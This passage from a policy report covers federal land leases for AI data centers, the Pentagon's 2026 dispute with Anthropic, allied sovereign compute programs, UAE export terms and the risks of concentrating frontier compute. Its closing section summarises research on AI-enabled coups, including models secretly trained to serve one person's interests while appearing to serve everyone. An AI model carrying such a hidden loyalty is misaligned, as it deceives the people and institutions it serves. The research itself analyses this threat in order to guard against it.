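If a host government refused badges to repair staff, chip failures would disable the cluster only slowly. If one accelerator in 20 fails each year, about 0.4 percent would fail in a month without repairs. Shutting out the people who run the cooling would stop the site much sooner. The Energy Department would have had less control over the electricity, because its Oak Ridge lease excluded utilities unless the two sides negotiated them, according to the Department of Energy (2025).

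The Army's demand for backup power is the closest thing to an emergency claim on computing, since a plant that has to supply the base in a blackout may have to cut off the data center. The military can't easily buy a large amount of computing through the lease itself, because *Leases*, the U.S. Code's section on military land, bars leases that commit the Pentagon to paying more than $500,000 a year. The Army could instead accept computing as rent or sign a separate contract.

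### When the government can end a lease

The military can revoke a lease of base land at any time unless the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force waives that right. It doesn't have to show that the tenant did anything wrong, and the law doesn't provide compensation for the tenant's buildings.

The waiver is probably the most valuable protection a tenant on a base can get. Once both sides have signed a lease without a revocation clause, a later secretary can't add one without the tenant's agreement. The secretary could also negotiate a narrower clause, such as one that lets the government end the lease only in a national emergency or for unpaid rent.

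The law also allows a lease to give the tenant the first right to buy the property, but only if the military revokes the lease in order to sell. That right wouldn't help a tenant if the military wanted the land back or was threatening revocation to get something else.

The Energy Department's main leasing power, Section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act, has no revocation rule, so the right to revoke a lease depends on what the department and the tenant write into it. For sites that are closing, a separate provision of the U.S. Code lets the secretary set whatever lease terms he considers appropriate to promote national security or the public interest. The department wanted broad termination rights at Oak Ridge.

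A government can also wait for the lease to expire. The Idaho terms offered an initial operating period of ten years or more, with renewals "considered upon formal review", according to Holland & Knight (2025). A gas plant can run for 30 years, so one built by a tenant with a ten-year lease could outlast the tenant's right to use it. In its latest offer, the Army halved its initial lease term to 25 years. A 2022 law in the U.S. Code calls for guidance on when a longer term is appropriate, though the Army may have had other reasons for the change.

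Lenders usually protect themselves by negotiating their own rights. In an ordinary commercial ground lease, the landlord has to tell the bank if the tenant defaults and give the bank time to fix the problem or bring in a new tenant. A bank would also want the government to pay off the loan if the government ended the lease early. The Army's latest offer leaves little room for these protections, because the main lease terms aren't negotiable and the tenant can't use the land as collateral.

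If the government broke a lease, the tenant could sue, but courts normally award money rather than order the government to keep its promise. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings banks. Some related cases took more than a decade. A tenant has a much weaker claim if the government uses a termination right in the lease, so the breadth of those rights matters more than the tenant's chances in court.

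### Hold-up on a one-gigawatt campus

Economists use the term "hold-up" for the power a landlord gains over a tenant that has made investments it can't move. Before construction, a company can refuse an unreasonable demand and build somewhere else, but once the campus is built, it has to pay for a second one if it leaves.

At the prices in Brookfield's plans for Paducah, a one-gigawatt campus would have roughly $17 billion in buildings and power plant and $39 billion in chips and other equipment. The owner can move the chips but not the buildings. Under the Idaho terms, construction was expected to take one to two years. If the chips sat idle for 18 months while the owner built a replacement campus, and the equipment lost its value evenly over four years, the delay would cost about $800 million a month, or $14 billion in total.

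Leaving would therefore cost the owner about $31 billion, so it would do better to accept any new demand that cost less, as long as the campus was still worth running. If the landlord demanded a tenth of the computing for free, that would cost the owner about $4 billion for each four-year generation of chips, so the owner would object but agree.

The $31 billion would fall to about $24 billion if the owner found temporary space for half the chips, and rise to about $41 billion if permits and financing took an extra year. The limit also falls as the chips age, because the owner loses little when old chips sit idle. An owner about to replace its chips could send the new ones to another site, so leaving would cost it little more than the new buildings.

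A landlord is unlikely to get anything close to the limit, since it would also lose if the tenant left. The base would lose its backup power, and the government would have an empty campus and a lawsuit. It would also have trouble finding the next tenant, because investors would hear about any tenant it pressured, and the United States wants to lease land at many more sites.

In the 1970s, governments were demanding better terms from foreign mining and oil companies that had already sunk their money, a pattern the political economist Raymond Vernon called the "obsolescing bargain." Later investors anticipated this and asked for stronger contracts. An AI data center's lenders will do the same, so a government that wants $50 billion of private money on its land may have to sign away most of its ability to make new demands. If it refuses, the data center may not be built there.

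### Developers who rent, or train in several places

The company that owns the buildings loses most if a lease ends. In Ohio that is SB Energy rather than OpenAI. A renter that owned its chips would lose the $14 billion in the example, but someone else would have paid for the buildings. If the renter leased the chips too, it might lose little except time.

Officials would also have to work through the owner. As SB Energy's landlord, the government could threaten it, but SB Energy can't change how OpenAI trains or sells its models, and it has a 20-year lease to honor. Officials have more influence before the developer moves in, if the owner needs their approval to sublet.

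A developer with several sites is even less vulnerable to its landlord. If it had four campuses of equal size and lost one, it would lose a quarter of its computing and could move its most important training run to another campus. When computing is scarce, the loss would slow the company's work but wouldn't stop it. The landlord would gain the most power over a developer that concentrated its frontier training at one federal site, as the SL5 draft would push it to do.

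### Powers that don't need a lease

A government can put pressure on an AI developer without owning the land under its data centers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order companies to put defense contracts ahead of other customers, and it covers services as well as goods. In an emergency, officials could presumably use it to claim computing time at a private data center as easily as at one on a military base. In 2023 the Biden administration also used the act to make developers report on their largest training runs, which gave officials some of the information a landlord might get from inspections. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically.

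It is much less clear that the act could force a company to change a model or drop its conditions of use. Requiring a company to fill an order first is different from requiring it to build a product it doesn't sell, and no court appears to have ruled on this for AI.

Export controls are a separate power. The Commerce Department can restrict foreign sales of advanced chips, and a January 2025 rule would have extended controls to the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it. These controls affect where a developer can sell and which foreign data centers can hold its models, but have much less effect on a training run in Ohio for American customers.

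The government can also stop buying from a company, and in 2026 the Pentagon tried to make its suppliers stop too.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In 2025 the company signed a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its contract terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with its models or switch them off, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

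In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. One threat would treat the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

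Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. Several civilian agencies, including the Energy Department, cut it off, most of them within hours. A dispute with the Pentagon could therefore also put a developer on Energy Department land in conflict with its landlord.

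Hegseth issued formal designations under two laws in early March, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures early in the case and ruled against most of them on August 27. One of the laws covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that Anthropic didn't fit that description. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a chance to respond first, and had no legal basis for the ban on outside business with contractors. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

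The appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, by two votes to one. The other law also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. It accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions, but said the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also disagreed with Lin about motive, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not the company's public statements.

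Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like the sabotage listed beside it. She warned that the government could otherwise designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions officials dislike, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit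 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch.

The Pentagon did all of this without owning any of the land or buildings where Anthropic trained its models. In California, Anthropic presented evidence that the measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But judges in Washington noted that investors had reportedly raised Anthropic's value above $900 billion since the exclusion. A procurement ban mostly threatens a company's sales to the government and its contractors. If Anthropic had trained Claude on an Army base, officials could have threatened the models it sells to everyone.

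With a lease the Army could revoke at will, the government might also have needed less legal justification. The Pentagon had to show that Anthropic met a definition of supply chain risk, and it failed under one law. The secretary would not have needed such a finding to revoke a lease. The First Amendment would still forbid revoking it to punish speech, but the tenant would have to prove that motive, and the two courts disagreed on that question in Anthropic's case.

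### When the government needs the company

A government may hesitate to use its power over a company whose products it depends on. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting where he threatened the company. The Pentagon then banned other contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. One day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. By August the government was discussing work with Mythos, Anthropic's newer model.

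But the Pentagon did act against Anthropic, while the United States was in a military conflict and still using Claude. Hegseth thought he could do so because he had "many other vendors to choose from". Dependence probably restrains a government only when it has no other supplier. Replacing Claude in classified work still took more than six months, which is a fair measure of how much leverage the dependence gave Anthropic.

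Hosting makes each side dependent on the other. An Army base that gets its backup power from a tenant can't evict the tenant without first replacing the power plant. At Portsmouth, ending the lease could cost the department SB Energy's cleanup money, stop payments to the county's schools and cause a diplomatic problem with Japan. Officials who have called a project vital to winning the AI race would also be embarrassed to close it.

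This protection weakens if the government becomes unhappy with one AI developer but not with the campus. The government could press the owner to replace that developer with a competitor while keeping the power plant, the jobs and the payments.

### Who wants this power and who fears it

Supporters of the Pentagon's position want the government to be able to rely on what it buys. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. It objects when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of something the military can't do without. This is the strongest argument on the Pentagon's side, because voters can remove a president who uses AI badly but have no say over an AI company's terms of service, and a commander can't base plans on a tool that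 may refuse the job.

The Pentagon could avoid much of this problem by buying from someone else, which both courts accepted it may do. The dispute was largely about what else it could do. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

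Other contractors worry too. The National Law Review points out that on the majority's reading, an ordinary software company could be a supply chain risk because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. CCIA, a technology trade association, calls the decision troubling and the result uncertain for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). OpenAI and Google compete with Anthropic, but some of their employees filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting it. Former CIA Director Leon Panetta backed a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

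The Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation also joined a brief supporting Anthropic. Both want stronger security at AI data centers, and the Institute for Progress wants the government to bargain for it. A group can support some government influence over AI developers and still object to this use of it.

The dispute should concern people who want government landlords to have more power for the sake of safety, because the Pentagon was pressing a developer to remove restrictions. A lease clause broad enough to let officials demand better protection for model weights might also let them demand fewer limits on surveillance. Narrower clauses would help. For example, a lease could let the government terminate if the tenant fails an independent security inspection and doesn't fix the problem within a set time, but give it no general right to terminate in the national interest.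 Lenders would also prefer this, since they could judge the risk before lending.

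## Public land and state supercomputers in allied countries

Like American agencies, allied governments offer AI companies land, grid connections, quicker permits and sometimes money. Several also own supercomputers and give researchers and companies time on them. Few of these programs set conditions on how developers protect their models. The main exception is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where American companies are helping to build one of the largest AI campuses outside the United States. The US government can set terms there because it controls the supply of chips.

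### Britain's AI Growth Zones

In January 2025 the British government announced AI Growth Zones, areas where it helps data center developers get planning permission and a connection to the grid. The land may be public or private, and companies finance, own and run the buildings. In November 2025 ministers promised cheaper electricity for data centers in zones in Scotland and northern England.

The first zone, Culham in Oxfordshire, most resembles the US Energy Department's sites. It is the campus of the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), a public body that researches nuclear fusion. Like the old uranium plants in Kentucky and Ohio, it has high-capacity power lines left over from earlier work, in this case a fusion experiment that shut down in 2023. The government wanted a private partner to build a 100-megawatt data center there and later expand it to 500 megawatts.

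So far the state has paid for a much smaller machine, Sunrise. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *£45M for UK’s first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy* describes it as a 1.4-megawatt machine for simulating fusion plasmas and reactor materials, which was due to start in June 2026. It would hold about 700 accelerators at two kilowatts each. dpa-AFX's *British, US Fusion Supercomputers To Be Linked Across Atlantic* (2026) calls Sunrise the first phase of Culham's computing infrastructure. The 100-megawatt data center does not appear to be under construction.

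In September 2026 the UKAEA and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, a US national laboratory, agreed to explore linking Sunrise with Princeton's AI computers so that both could train the same models. Fusion researchers have good reasons to pool their data, but a machine permanently linked to a laboratory on another continent would be a poor place to keep secret model weights.

OpenAI paused its British project, Stargate UK, in April 2026. City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* quotes the company as saying it will go ahead with the project once regulation and energy costs allow long-term investment.

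OpenAI had little to pause in Stargate UK, because it had agreed only to "explore" using up to 8,000 accelerators from the British data center company Nscale in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. The one named site was Cobalt Park, in the northeastern growth zone. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* reports that the site had about 35 megawatts of existing data centers and that nobody had applied for permission to build more. OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project, according to a Guardian investigation described in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026).

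Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, told Computer Weekly that OpenAI was probably also limiting its risks before a stock market listing and pressing the government for clearer support. The arrangement with the government was a memorandum of understanding, so ministers had no lease or contract to enforce when the company changed its mind.

Electricity may be the harder problem. Nscale also planned Britain's largest AI supercomputer, in Essex, with Microsoft as the main customer. Microsoft dropped out after learning that the site might not get enough grid power until the early to mid-2030s, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026). A government that could move such a project up the grid queue would help it more than by providing land.

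Two larger projects do not appear to be running yet. Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer* mentions a 500-megawatt site that the American company CoreWeave is building in Lanarkshire, Scotland, and a one-gigawatt data center that North Lincolnshire Council has approved.

### Public supercomputers in Britain and the European Union

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is Britain's main public AI supercomputer. The government paid about £225 million for it, and it has been fully open since July 2025. Its 5,448 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips draw about five megawatts. Researchers and companies apply for time through a national program, the AI Research Resource, and successful applicants pay nothing. In 2023 the government promised priority access for its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

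For each of the European Union's AI factories, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body, uses money from the EU and its member states to buy or upgrade a supercomputer. A national computing center hosts the machine, and advisers help start-ups use it. The EU chose 19 factories in 2024 and 2025, including one in Germany around JUPITER, which EuroHPC owns.

Companies apply for a fixed number of accelerator-hours. The smallest grants cover up to 5,000 hours and the next tier covers up to 50,000, with larger awards for the most demanding projects. A grant of 50,000 hours would run 100 accelerators for about three weeks. That is generous for a start-up adapting an existing model, but a training run on 100,000 accelerators would use it up in half an hour.

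In 2025 the European Commission proposed raising €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced accelerators each. Companies would supply much of the money, and public bodies would get computing time in return for their share. At the equipment prices in Brookfield's plans for Paducah, €20 billion would equip about two gigafactories. None appears to be running.

EuroHPC's founding law allows it to exclude suppliers on security grounds. This provision could keep a distrusted manufacturer's hardware out of a machine, but it doesn't require a data center to withstand a foreign intelligence service. The EU's main stated motive is technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign companies.

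### Canada, Japan and South Korea

In 2024 Canada set aside C$2 billion over five years for private data centers, public supercomputers and help with smaller companies' computing bills. One of its first large grants, up to C$240 million, went to the Canadian developer Cohere to buy capacity at a new data center in Ontario. The American company CoreWeave would operate the data center, a flagship of Canada's "sovereign" computing.

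Japan's ABCI 3.0, which belongs to a government research institute, is slightly larger than Isambard-AI. It opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 accelerators. Japan also subsidizes cloud companies such as Sakura Internet and SoftBank under an economic security law that treats cloud computing as a critical supply and aims to prevent foreign suppliers from cutting Japan off.

In 2025 South Korea invited companies to help build a National AI Computing Center, with the state holding 51 percent and a right to make its partners buy it out. Two rounds of bidding attracted no offers. Investors refused these terms before they had built anything, as the hold-up problem predicts. The government then cut its planned share to below 30 percent and dropped the buyout clause, and a group led by Samsung SDS bid. The plan is for 15,000 accelerators by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030.

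South Korea has bought about 13,000 accelerators and put them in private cloud companies' data centers, whereas the American arrangement puts private chips on public land.

In most of these countries, "sovereign" computing means machines that are subject to local law and open to local users. A British company that stores its data in Bristol avoids some exposure to American courts, but its model gets no extra protection from hackers. Britain designated all its data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, which gives operators government support during serious incidents. The designation covers data centers on private land as well as those in the growth zones, so it isn't a condition of hosting in a zone.

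### What the UAE has built

The UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi is the clearest case of a foreign state hosting American frontier developers on a large scale. The full campus is planned to have five gigawatts of capacity on about 26 square kilometers. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

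In the UAE, the state's main contribution is coordination. State-backed companies plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together, so a developer doesn't have to queue for a grid connection. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that two of these companies are building a one-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centers. The country will need the extra power because Stargate UAE at full load would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers use today.

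Officials have made conflicting claims about progress. In February 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that the UAE could add 200 to 500 megawatts every quarter from the summer (Saseendran, *UAE unveils world's largest AI chip with 4 trillion transistors*, 2026). In May the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that the first chips had arrived and the first 200 megawatts would start "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In June officials put the first phase at 500 megawatts (Zawya, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*, 2026).

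The 200-megawatt figure is more credible, since later reports repeat it. The National reported on October 27 that the first phase was still going ahead but that its progress was unclear. Nobody appears to have announced that the phase is running.

The Iran war has also changed the plan. In April, a month after Iranian strikes damaged Amazon's data centers in the UAE, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American forces. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cites four people who expect the five-gigawatt campus to become a network of data centers across the country. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. Several smaller sites would be harder to destroy than one campus, but each would need its own guards and power supply, and they would be better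 suited to running models than to training the largest ones.

### Announced and running capacity

| Project | What the state provides | Announced | Running in late 2026 | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culham, UK | Public land, grid connection, money for Sunrise | 500 MW | At most 1.4 MW (Sunrise) | Fusion researchers so far |
| Stargate UK | Growth zone support | Up to 31,000 accelerators | None; paused | OpenAI's customers |
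| Isambard-AI, UK | The machine and time on it | 5,448 accelerators | 5,448 | Researchers, some companies |
| JUPITER, Germany | The machine and time on it | About 24,000 accelerators | About 24,000 | Researchers, European companies |
| EU gigafactories | Part of the money | Up to five, about 100,000 accelerators each | None apparent | European developers |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | The machine and time on it | 6,128 accelerators | 6,128 | Researchers, Japanese companies |
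| National AI Computing Center, South Korea | Part of the money | 50,000 accelerators by 2030 | None apparent | Korean companies and researchers |
| UAE-US AI Campus | Land, power, planning | 5 GW | None confirmed; 200 MW due by the end of 2026 | American developers, UAE government and companies |

None of the public supercomputers could realistically train a frontier model today. A training run that needs 100,000 accelerators for 90 days would take just over a year on JUPITER and about four and a half years on Isambard-AI, even if their older chips were as fast as new ones and no one else used the machines.

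State supercomputers can still train models that would have led the field a few years ago. Based on reported figures for the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, JUPITER could repeat that run in about a month. That may be enough computing power for a national program that wants a capable model in its country's language.

The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would support about 100,000 accelerators, enough for the training run in this example. But the site's backers mostly describe it as a place for running models. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the full gigawatt could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models, and the ambassador spoke of serving half the world's population. A site used that way would hold finished weights from several developers, so it would be an attractive target for thieves even if nobody trained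 models there.

### The security terms Washington set

Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. The published rules mostly govern who may receive the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department licensed sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company. It attached security and reporting requirements but published few details.

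In July 2026 the department removed the license requirement for a list of approved recipients in the UAE. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the list covers:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, whose approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless the department acts.
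- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Under the rule, G42 and Core42 will have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the expiry date. The rule doesn't specify what a company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser would have to do to qualify.

The rule sets no standard for guarding the buildings, vetting staff or protecting model weights. One of its few links to physical security is that the American companies can more easily import equipment such as thermal cameras for their data centers.

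A license lets officials attach conditions to a particular sale, so removing the requirement gives up some control. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that earlier licenses for G42 had been contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told her that the new system leaves no room for that debate within the administration. The UAE is the only country in its new export category that belongs to none of the multilateral export control groups. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the change. She cited reported concerns that sensitive technology could be diverted to China, as well as a stake that the royal behind G42 had bought in the Trump family's crypto company.

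The administration has good arguments too. The UAE has been a close military partner against Iran, and American companies will run much of the hardware. Chinese suppliers would probably offer to help if the United States refused, and Washington would then have no say.

A 2024 American program let the Commerce Department approve foreign data center operators in advance after reviewing their physical security, network security and customers. A January 2025 rule that also covered model weights would have added detailed security requirements for large operators. In November 2026 the department formally rescinded the 2025 rule and removed both the control on weights and the approval program, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Developers of the most capable closed models can now send their weights to Abu Dhabi without the license that the 2025 rule would have required.

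Saudi Arabia is outside the UAE's export category, so its buyers still need licenses.

### Who enforces the terms

The November rule is also meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center outside the United States will give a company based in China or another restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. The threshold equals roughly 330 of Nvidia's B200 accelerators, or about 0.3 percent of the chips that the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would support.

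An inspector in the building couldn't see which customer was using those 330 chips, so enforcement depends on records. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep evidence of how the data center checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data center won't supply this information, the government will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers already installed chips if the operator later starts serving a restricted customer.

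Nvidia and the server manufacturers are the first line of enforcement for export controls, although they earn money from each sale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stations an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. Site visits there depend on Emirati cooperation, whereas the draft lease at Oak Ridge gave officials their own right to enter. Any joint international facility would raise the same question of who can inspect it without the host's permission.

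Washington's strongest remaining tool is its control over the next shipment of chips. It can't easily recover the chips already in Abu Dhabi, but they lose value quickly and G42 will want new ones. American officials can use the April 2027 expiry date to ask for better security, including the protection for model weights that the current terms omit.

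## The risks of putting frontier compute in a few state-secured places

The campuses planned in Ohio, Kentucky and Abu Dhabi would each have enough accelerators for a frontier training run. Some officials and commentators want the state to go further and gather a country's best AI work into one national project. Critics of this concentration have four main worries. One attack or accident could destroy the capacity. A small group could misuse a powerful system that nobody else has. Secrecy could keep outsiders from noticing that a system is unsafe. A rival state could see a guarded data center as a weapons program, and either race to catch up or sabotage it.

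### Proposals for a national AI project

The best-known proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the first was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. According to eWeek, the commission also wanted the executive branch to fund leading AI companies through multi-year contracts and the Pentagon to give AI projects a "DX" rating. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others.

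Despite the name, these measures would mostly give private companies money and priority for parts. They don't require a secret site or state ownership. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes something much closer to the original Manhattan Project. The government uses the Defense Production Act to send chips to a compound in the American desert, where top researchers try to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Critics of a national project often have such a compound in mind, but Congress has not funded one.

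State ownership also has supporters on the left. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for the government to confiscate AI companies because he thinks a few "oligarchs" control a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer replies in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution produces calls for central management or government ownership. That is true, but it doesn't show that the calls are always wrong. Governments kept nuclear weapons out of private hands, and few people think that was a mistake.

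Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. At least one large difference is that the government was the atomic bomb's first builder and only customer, whereas private companies already make frontier models and sell them to the public.

### One attack or outage

A failure in shared power or cooling can stop a whole training run, and buildings on the same campus may depend on one gas pipeline or a few large transformers. Replacing a large transformer can take two years or more, by which time many of the chips it served would be close to obsolete.

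Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 showed that nearby backups can fail together. The strikes took two of the three availability zones in Amazon's United Arab Emirates region offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Kahn (2026) reports that banking and payment services failed. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

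Those zones were in separate buildings some distance apart. The 17 buildings planned for the Ohio campus would be on one stretch of land.

If a site failed, a developer with checkpoints saved elsewhere would still need somewhere to continue the run, and few companies are likely to have hundreds of thousands of spare accelerators. The practical defense is to own several large sites, each running useful work, and to move the most important job to another site if its own fails. This requires no extra chips, but it means more copies of the model to guard.

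### One site or ten

Keeping model weights at more sites lowers the chance of losing every site but raises the chance of theft. Suppose that each site has a 5 percent chance of being destroyed each year and a separate 5 percent chance of having its weights stolen, and that what happens at one site doesn't affect the others. If *n* sites each hold the weights, the chance of losing every site in a given year is 0.05ⁿ, and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

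| Sites holding the weights | Chance of losing every site in a year | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 14% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 23% |
| 10 | About 1 in 10 trillion | 40% |

Splitting the compute among ten sites instead of one makes total loss almost impossible but makes theft eight times as likely in any given year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft would be 40 percent with one site and more than 99 percent with ten. The average damage is 5 percent of capacity a year either way, but with ten sites the losses would be smaller and more likely.

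Whether one site or ten is better depends on how the harm of a theft compares with the harm of a total loss. If losing one site out of ten does no harm, an assumption that favors spreading out, then ten sites avoid a 5 percent chance of total loss but add 35 percentage points to the chance of theft. Even with that assumption, one site is better if a theft would do more than about a seventh as much harm as a total loss. Someone who expects stolen weights to be used in cyberattacks on hospitals will probably think it would, but a general who relies on the model during a war may disagree.

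The table also supports a compromise. Two or three sites provide most of the protection against total loss that ten would, with much less added theft risk. A developer could also run ten sites but keep its newest weights at only three and use the rest for older models.

These estimates rest on partly wrong assumptions, including that the sites fail independently. If one percentage point of each site's 5 percent chance of being lost comes from a war in which the enemy would destroy every site, the chance of losing all ten is about 1 percent, not one in ten trillion. Thefts will also tend to happen together if the ten sites use the same vulnerable software, and the chance of at least one theft then falls from 40 percent toward 5 percent.

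It is also doubtful that each of several sites would be protected as well as a single site. A government or company with one site can spend its whole security budget and use its best people there. If that site had a 5 percent yearly risk of theft, each of ten sites would need a yearly risk of only about 0.5 percent to keep the overall risk the same. That would be hard to achieve with a tenth of the money and experts at each site.

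But an intelligence service is more likely to mount the kind of operation that Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand if everything it wants is in one place. In the example, a single site would still be the better choice against theft unless the extra attention made a theft there more than eight times as likely.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the nonprofit research group calls a rough note, considers centralizing AGI projects rather than data centers. The group expects a single project to have better security because it would have more resources and fewer systems to defend. But it also expects more serious attacks, which might come sooner and leave the project less time to prepare. Some weaknesses also grow with total size, since a merged project with as many employees as ten separate ones has about as many people to bribe.

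Forethought concludes that merging AI projects would probably do more to protect model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which would have the skill and an even stronger motive to steal them. This seems right, so a single guarded site makes most sense for someone who worries more about criminals and small states than about Chinese intelligence.

The one-site figures also stop applying once the developer copies the model to other data centers to sell access.

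### A small group with exclusive control

Seizing power usually requires many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. In a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought argued that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the soldiers' and officials' work.

They described three ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AI systems built to obey that leader alone. Someone could give a model a secret loyalty, training it to serve one person's interests while it appears to serve everyone. Or a few people could have sole access to systems that are exceptionally good at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

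A closed government site makes it easier for one person or group to gain sole access to frontier compute. The guards, clearances and isolated networks that keep out thieves also keep out people who might notice misuse. Two-person rules would do little to stop a senior official who can give orders to both people.

Forethought's note on a single AI project gives three reasons to expect power to concentrate. When a project has no competitors, fewer people have both the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. The project also has less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world falls further behind the people who control them. And with only one project to follow, the White House can become much more involved than it could if there were five.

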